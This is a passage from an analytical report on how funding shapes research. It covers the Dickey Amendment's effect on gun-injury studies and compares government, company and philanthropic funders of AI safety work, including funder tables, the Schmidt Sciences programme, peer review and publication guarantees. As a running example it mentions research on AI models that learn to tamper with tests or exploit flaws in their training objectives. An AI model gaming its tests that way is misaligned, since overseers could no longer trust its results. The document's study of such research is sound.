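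The history of gun-injury research shows how avoidance can spread through an agency. In 1996 Congress adopted the Dickey Amendment, which barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from using its injury-prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control". The clause did not forbid research on guns, but Congress also moved $2.6 million of the CDC's budget, the amount the agency had spent on gun-injury research the year before, to work on other injuries.

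The CDC then stopped funding nearly all research on the subject. Officials could not be sure which findings a hostile member of Congress would regard as advocacy, and they had just seen the penalty a mistake might bring. David Stark and Nigam Shah's 2017 analysis compared gun violence with other leading causes of death in the United States. Between 2004 and 2015, research on gun violence received less than 2 per cent of the federal funding expected from the death toll and produced about 5 per cent of the expected publications.

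Those figures overstate the amendment's own effect. Research on falls received even less money per death, though Congress had never discouraged it. The effect of the clause is also hard to separate from that of the budget cut because they came at the same time, as the Mansfield Amendment and a larger defence cut had in 1969.

In 2018 Congress made clear that the CDC could study the causes of gun violence, and for fiscal 2020 it provided $25 million, split between the CDC and NIH. It left the ban on advocacy in place. The ban's wording therefore mattered less than what officials thought Congress meant by it and whether they had a budget for the work.

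Some researchers had carried on with other support. Garen Wintemute, an emergency doctor at the University of California, Davis, spent more than $1 million of his own money on gun research. Others moved to different subjects, and young scientists had little reason to enter a field with so few grants, so a new budget could not immediately make up for the shortage of trained researchers. Relabelling could have hidden some of the remaining work, for example by listing a study of gun deaths as a study of suicide, but it could not have produced grants that the CDC was unwilling to make.

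### Measuring the effect in AI safety

A good comparison group would be hard to find for a similar study of AI safety, because the field is young and growing quickly. If a funded team doubles its output of alignment papers in two years while the rest of the field does the same, the grant may have changed nothing. Furman and colleagues could use RNA interference as a comparison because stem-cell researchers could not easily take it up. But a machine-learning group can often move between ordinary robustness research and alignment using the same computers, so a new alignment programme would probably change both fields.

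Other funders make the comparison even harder. A team that loses a government competition may receive money from a company or charity for the same project. An economist would then find little difference between winners and losers, and might wrongly conclude that funding has no effect. The stem-cell study had this problem at Harvard, but it could compare rich universities with poorer ones that had fewer other sources of money.

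Frequent name changes, such as the recent switch from "AI" to "SI", would also distort the text comparisons that Myers and Popp used. Experts in the field could instead compare the methods and data, ideally without seeing the title, abstract or funder's name, but this is slow and expensive.

Timing also makes the effect of funding hard to measure. The Hughes scientists did not pull ahead of the comparison group until four or five years after their appointment. AI Forge revises its list of challenges so often that any long-term effect of one version would be hard to separate from the effects of the many later ones.

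The UK's Alignment Project is one of the better places to study how funding redirects researchers, because 41 proposals reached its shortlist without winning a grant. Azoulay and colleagues had no such list of runners-up for the Hughes awards. Researchers could follow the winners and runners-up for several years, record who else paid them, and compare their later experiments with those they ran before July 2025. The comparison would still miss any redirection that happened while the institute's experts helped shortlisted teams revise their proposals.

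## Government money compared with company and philanthropic money

Researchers who turn down government money to avoid its conditions usually need another funder. In AI safety, the other funders are mostly AI companies and a small group of very rich donors, who have their own ways of influencing what researchers study.

### Who pays for AI safety research

Nobody publishes a total for what governments, companies and charities spend on AI safety research outside companies. The best figures are for charities. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the online grant-making platform last updated on 1 November, gives these estimates in millions of dollars:

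| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 |
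| Sum of the rows | 566 | 1,852 |

The sums count some money twice, because several of these funders give through one another. They also include a good deal of spending on things other than research. Coefficient Giving, for example, which helped pay for NSF's 2023 safety programme when it was called Open Philanthropy, also supports training courses and new organisations. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The funder expected to pass $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone.

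Some of the other estimates are much less certain. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit that also covers animal welfare. Manifund based its Longview estimate on a recruitment page that Longview has since taken down. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) had estimated about $350 million by doubling Longview's giving for the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had not published a list of its AI grants by November. According to its *Resilience in the age of AI*, the foundation's programme also covers pandemics, cyberattacks and the effects of AI on young people.

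Government programmes specifically for AI safety are much smaller. The Alignment Project shared about £27 million of pooled money among 60 projects, and AI Forge's first round may be worth around $10 million. These and the other known programmes in the United States, Britain and Canada probably total tens of millions of dollars a year. This rough guess leaves out the European Union and China, as well as ordinary grants, which may fund robustness research not labelled as safety. But even if only a tenth of the charitable money expected for 2026 went to research, that would be about $185 million, probably more than those government programmes combined.

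AI companies spend heavily on their own safety teams but have publicly promised outsiders fairly little cash. In 2026 OpenAI announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, and Mercor, which sells AI training data, set up a $5 million fund. Google DeepMind also joined ARIA and several charities in offering up to $10 million for research on groups of AI agents. These commitments total at most $22.5 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes an older joint fund that raised just over $10 million from four AI companies and several charitable donors. Manifund reports that this fund seems to be winding down. Computing power is a larger contribution. In October 2026 NVIDIA promised British researchers computing that it valued at $250 million over five years.

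Public money is much more important to AI research as a whole. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) examined the funders acknowledged in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. Public agencies or nonprofits had funded 51 per cent of the papers and companies about 10 per cent, while the rest named no funder. The three most common funders in the wider set of papers they traced were all public. Companies' real share was probably higher, because scientists sometimes forget to acknowledge support and free access to a model may not count as funding. Still, cuts to general AI grants could damage the research that safety work builds on, even if charities paid for every project labelled as safety research.

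### Models, computing power and jobs

A company can influence a study without paying for it. For example, a scientist studying when a model learns to tamper with tests needs a capable model, and preferably copies of it from several stages of training. Only the developer can supply those copies, and it can refuse. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) say in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that academic partnerships with AI companies typically give the company power to approve publication. They don't measure how often this happens. Such a term would give a company the kind of control over papers that Stanford went to court to keep from the government.

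Industry jobs influence researchers while they are still students. Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2025) report in *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* that the share of AI PhDs taking jobs in industry rose from 41 per cent in 2011 to 71 per cent in 2022. A student who wants one of those jobs has good reason to choose a problem that companies care about, even if a public grant pays for the doctorate.

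Strauss and colleagues compared 9,439 papers on generative AI that five large AI companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies' safety research increasingly focused on alignment and on testing models before release, while academics did most of the influential work on ethics and bias. Only about 4 per cent of company papers dealt with high-stakes uses or harms such as misinformation, persuasion and bad medical advice.

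The universities did little better, at 6 per cent, so commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation. The two groups differed more in the subjects they chose. Misinformation came up in about 1.5 per cent of university papers and 0.5 per cent of company papers, while invented facts and coding errors came up in 0.8 per cent of university papers and 1.6 per cent of company papers. This pattern fits companies' commercial interests, because a chatbot that makes things up drives away customers, whereas much of the harm from misinformation falls on other people. But the numbers are small, with only eight company papers on misinformation, and they come from keyword searches of titles and abstracts.

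Gnewuch and Ruas's study suggests that other scientists pay more attention to company-funded research. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or nonprofit funding and 10 for papers without acknowledged funding. This may be because companies choose strong teams or pay for widely used software.

The study's better-known comparison is less reliable. It reports that 12 per cent of company-funded papers were highly cited, against 4 per cent of papers with public or nonprofit funding. These percentages match each group's h-index (the largest number *h* for which *h* papers have at least *h* citations each) divided by its number of papers. The h-index was 570 for company-funded papers and 893 for the much larger public and nonprofit group, so a paper in the second group needed 323 more citations to count as highly cited.

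The data also show little sign of a company echo chamber. Company-funded papers cited one another slightly more than average, but this tendency was stronger in the other two groups.

### Grants for research with people

Funders of every type may be neglecting research on how AI affects people. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. It asked about studies that collect data directly from people through experiments, interviews or fieldwork. The biggest obstacle to these studies was lack of time, followed by lack of money. One interviewee said a computational paper cost less than $1,000. Another lost a major grant and had to give up a roughly $300,000 study of how people interact with AI.

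Bo and colleagues argue that funders discourage such studies by writing their calls around technical alignment, citing an OpenAI grant programme and the Alignment Project as examples. They base this on their own reading of the calls rather than on their interviews. The one interviewee they describe as a grant reviewer had seen promising movement towards including social research. The Alignment Project is an imperfect example because it invited economists and cognitive scientists to apply. The interview sample came largely from one conference, and people who agreed to be interviewed were probably more interested than most in this kind of research.

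One doctoral student described a plan to relabel their work for a supervisor rather than a funder. The supervisor cared mainly about improving AI systems' test scores, so the student intended to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research.

### A small circle of donors

Charitable money comes from fewer people than the list of funders suggests. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz provide most of Coefficient Giving's money. Moskovitz also supplied about $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn supplied the other $34 million. Both men are also funding Lightcone Commons. An applicant whom all three organisations reject has therefore been assessed by three sets of evaluators, but much of the money comes from the same few donors. A version of the *AI Safety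 Funder Bulletin* (2026) on the forum LessWrong says that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time.

Coefficient Giving usually looks for projects itself instead of waiting for applications. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. The organisation approved an initial $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. Its $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment organisation, is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. ARPA's computing office gave trusted researchers similar freedom in the 1960s.

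Donors' beliefs about the future affect what they fund. Coefficient Giving says it is hurrying partly because AI may transform the world within the next few years. A funder that thinks this has less reason to support a theory that needs ten years to develop, though Coefficient Giving also supports work with a longer payoff.

Private funders can also punish recipients for their opinions in ways that the American government probably cannot. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant because of the recipient's public statements, which it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The First Amendment doesn't apply to a private fund, but if NSF had ended a grant for the same reason, the recipient could have made the argument that succeeded in the University of California case.

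### The Schmidt Sciences programme

Schmidt Sciences has the charitable programme most like a government call for university research. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, funds the foundation with Wendy Schmidt. Its 2026 competition offered up to $1 million for smaller projects and $1 million to $5 million or more for larger ones, with projects lasting one to three years. Researchers in any country could apply. Besides money, Schmidt Sciences provides computing power, software engineers and credits for using companies' models.

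Schmidt Sciences lists fit with its research agenda as its first criterion. According to *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), the agenda covers why models learn aims that their developers did not intend, how to measure and correct the problem, and how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Applicants don't have to match a listed question exactly. One listed question concerns models that exploit flaws in their training objectives, so the scientist studying test tampering could apply without redirecting or relabelling the work.

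The agenda also lists subjects that the programme will not fund, including AI governance and any research on fairness and bias that is unrelated to the agenda's questions. AI Forge's first list left out governance too, although a defence agency and a scientific charity have very different purposes. A researcher who wants to study how governments could regulate AI developers would therefore gain nothing by moving from one funder to the other.

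The scope of the exclusion is not entirely clear. Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes out-of-scope policy work more narrowly than the agenda does, as research "focused on advocating for specific policy or legislation". A study measuring whether an AI safety law works might be acceptable under that definition but not under the agenda. The Dickey Amendment's ban on advocacy led officials to avoid nearly all gun research, so some applicants would probably avoid AI policy here too. A related call, described in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, explicitly bans lobbying and political activity, possibly because American tax law limits lobbying by charities.

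Schmidt Sciences usually pays through a gift letter, which has fewer contractual terms than a conventional grant. But it funds multi-year projects one year at a time, and each later gift depends on progress towards the goals in the proposal. If the scientist found that the proposed cause had nothing to do with the tampering, the foundation might see this as progress or as a reason to stop funding the project. It can pay for several years at once where national law requires this for hiring, but most researchers face a funding decision every year. It caps overheads at 10 per cent, so a university has to cover the rest of its administrative and building costs from other sources.

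A programme of this size also depends on very few people. Manifund estimates that two staff work on AI safety. The head of the programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. By November, the foundation had not announced winners from any of its three AI safety calls that year, although it had promised two of the decisions for the summer.

### Public money as a counterweight

Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* argues that companies often have too little reason to pay for basic safety research, because its benefits are spread widely and may take a long time to arrive. Economists often use the same argument to justify government funding of science.

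Taufer and colleagues argue that the American government has to support many ideas with no obvious commercial use, because nobody can predict which one will lead to the next advance. Their example is Andrew Barto's research on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for success. NSF supported his work long before companies built products on it. They add that large technology companies have little incentive to give resources to possible competitors, which makes it harder for outsiders to assess the companies' models.

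Universities could use public money to check companies' claims instead of trying to build larger models. Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that universities cannot compete with corporate laboratories at the frontier and should concentrate on judging the quality of research, keeping it reproducible and acting as a counterweight to private interests. This work needs a sponsor whose income doesn't depend on the products being examined. A government can also keep funding research after a donor has lost interest or run out of money. Government officials answer to courts, auditors and a legislature. Congress blocked the OMB grants rule and judges restored cancelled grants, whereas an applicant rejected by Coefficient Giving has nowhere to appeal.

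This argument is convincing for AI research in general, where public funders still support far more papers than companies do. The claim that government is the only large counterweight is harder to defend in AI safety, where one charitable funder now expects to commit $1 billion in a year. Taufer and colleagues also stand to gain from public funding, since they are mostly university researchers and NSF supported their paper. Some of their reasons for public funding would give the government a stake in the results. They want the United States to stay ahead of China, and they list aligning models with "American values and ethics" among the problems to solve.

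### The government as an interested party

Governments buy AI systems and encourage others to buy them. Private investment in defence technology reached record levels in 2025, and Chatham House attributes much of the interest to expectations of high government spending. NVIDIA's *The UK's 'Goldilocks Moment for AI'* describes British ministers appearing alongside the company's chief executive to celebrate new AI investments. NVIDIA is now also providing the computing power for British research on the dangers of AI agents.

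A critic could argue that a government is a worse sponsor than a company. OpenAI wants its products to look safe, but its competitor Anthropic has no reason to protect them. A government may buy, promote and regulate AI while also funding research on it. It can also classify findings, and in 2025 one president's orders led several agencies to cancel grants at the same time. A finding that AI agents could never be reliable enough for combat would embarrass both the officials who had bought them and those who had promised economic growth from AI.

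This conflict is more serious for some research questions than for others. A buyer loses if a product fails, so a defence ministry has good reason to pay for research on test tampering, at least until it commits to a particular system. Like the Alignment Project's partners, it has less reason to ask whether anyone should build such systems at all. Some charitable donors are more willing to support work on that question. Tallinn's priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, include speed limits for AI development, liability laws and off-switches.

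### Arm's-length councils

Some countries put an independent council between politicians and individual grants. Britain's version is called the Haldane principle, after Viscount Haldane, whose committee reported on the organisation of government in 1918. Today, ministers set the budget and broad priorities, while experts choose the projects. A 2017 act requires ministers to "have regard to" the principle when they fund or direct the main public research funder, UK Research and Innovation. The act defines it as deciding on individual proposals after evaluating their quality and likely impact, for example through peer review.

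This makes it difficult for a minister to block a single study because of its title, as American officials did using keyword lists, but the minister can still close the programme that would have funded it. A council can also make a poor decision without political interference, as the Science Research Council arguably did when it asked James Lighthill to judge AI. The legal duty also does not cover grants that a department makes itself. When OpenAI contributed to the Alignment Project, it praised UK AISI's experience of running research programmes, but the institute is part of a government department, so the duty does not protect researchers it funds.

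Some charities have rules that reduce financial conflicts of interest, though these rules can't address shared beliefs. Coefficient Giving says that by default it donates its stakes in AI companies to a malaria charity, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it supports. The Astralis Foundation refuses money from governments, major AI companies and those companies' employees.

### Peer review and longer awards

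Peer review makes it harder for one official to reward friends or reject an applicant for political reasons. Its main weakness is that reviewers usually see only proposals that fit the call. A panel of excellent scientists can identify the best answer to one of AI Forge's challenges, but it can't replace the challenge with a better question, and a governing council of officials makes the final choice.

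Reviewers also bring the preferences of their discipline. In Bo and colleagues' survey, technical researchers favored studies with people less strongly than social researchers did, even when judging the same risks. A panel made up entirely of machine-learning experts would therefore probably undervalue some good proposals, even without instruction from the funder. Adding a psychologist might help, though the panel would then need to agree on what counts as good evidence.

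A longer award protects a researcher from having to compete for money again soon after an unwelcome result. The Hughes scientists' experience suggests that longer awards can also encourage riskier work. But a five-year grant that the funder may end on 30 days' notice offers much less security than its stated length implies. Long awards also leave less money for newcomers. A funder with $10 million a year can start ten one-year projects a year at $1 million each. If every project lasts five years at the same yearly cost, the funder can start an average of only two a year.

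### Several funders and guaranteed publication

Having several funders helps when they decide separately. If each of three funders has a 70 per cent chance of rejecting a good but awkward proposal, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all three reject it is about 34 per cent. If they all follow the same adviser, the chance stays at 70 per cent. AI safety funding is somewhere between these cases because donors and advisers overlap. For example, the founder of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' programme.

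Organisations can still gain some protection by having several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among FAR.AI's backers. If one of them left, the others could keep at least part of the work going. They might not manage this if Coefficient Giving, the largest, left, since it accounts for more than half of the charitable money that Manifund expects in 2026.

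A guarantee of publication that allows short security delays would rule out the kind of clause Stanford refused, but it would not help with studies that researchers never begin. Funders could make some missing results visible by publishing a list of every award and asking teams to register experiments in advance, as medical researchers do with clinical trials.

The company that supplies the model would also have to guarantee the scientist's freedom to publish. Even if an agency promised complete freedom to publish on test tampering, a company with a right of approval could still stop the paper. The scientist would need written promises from both before starting the experiments.
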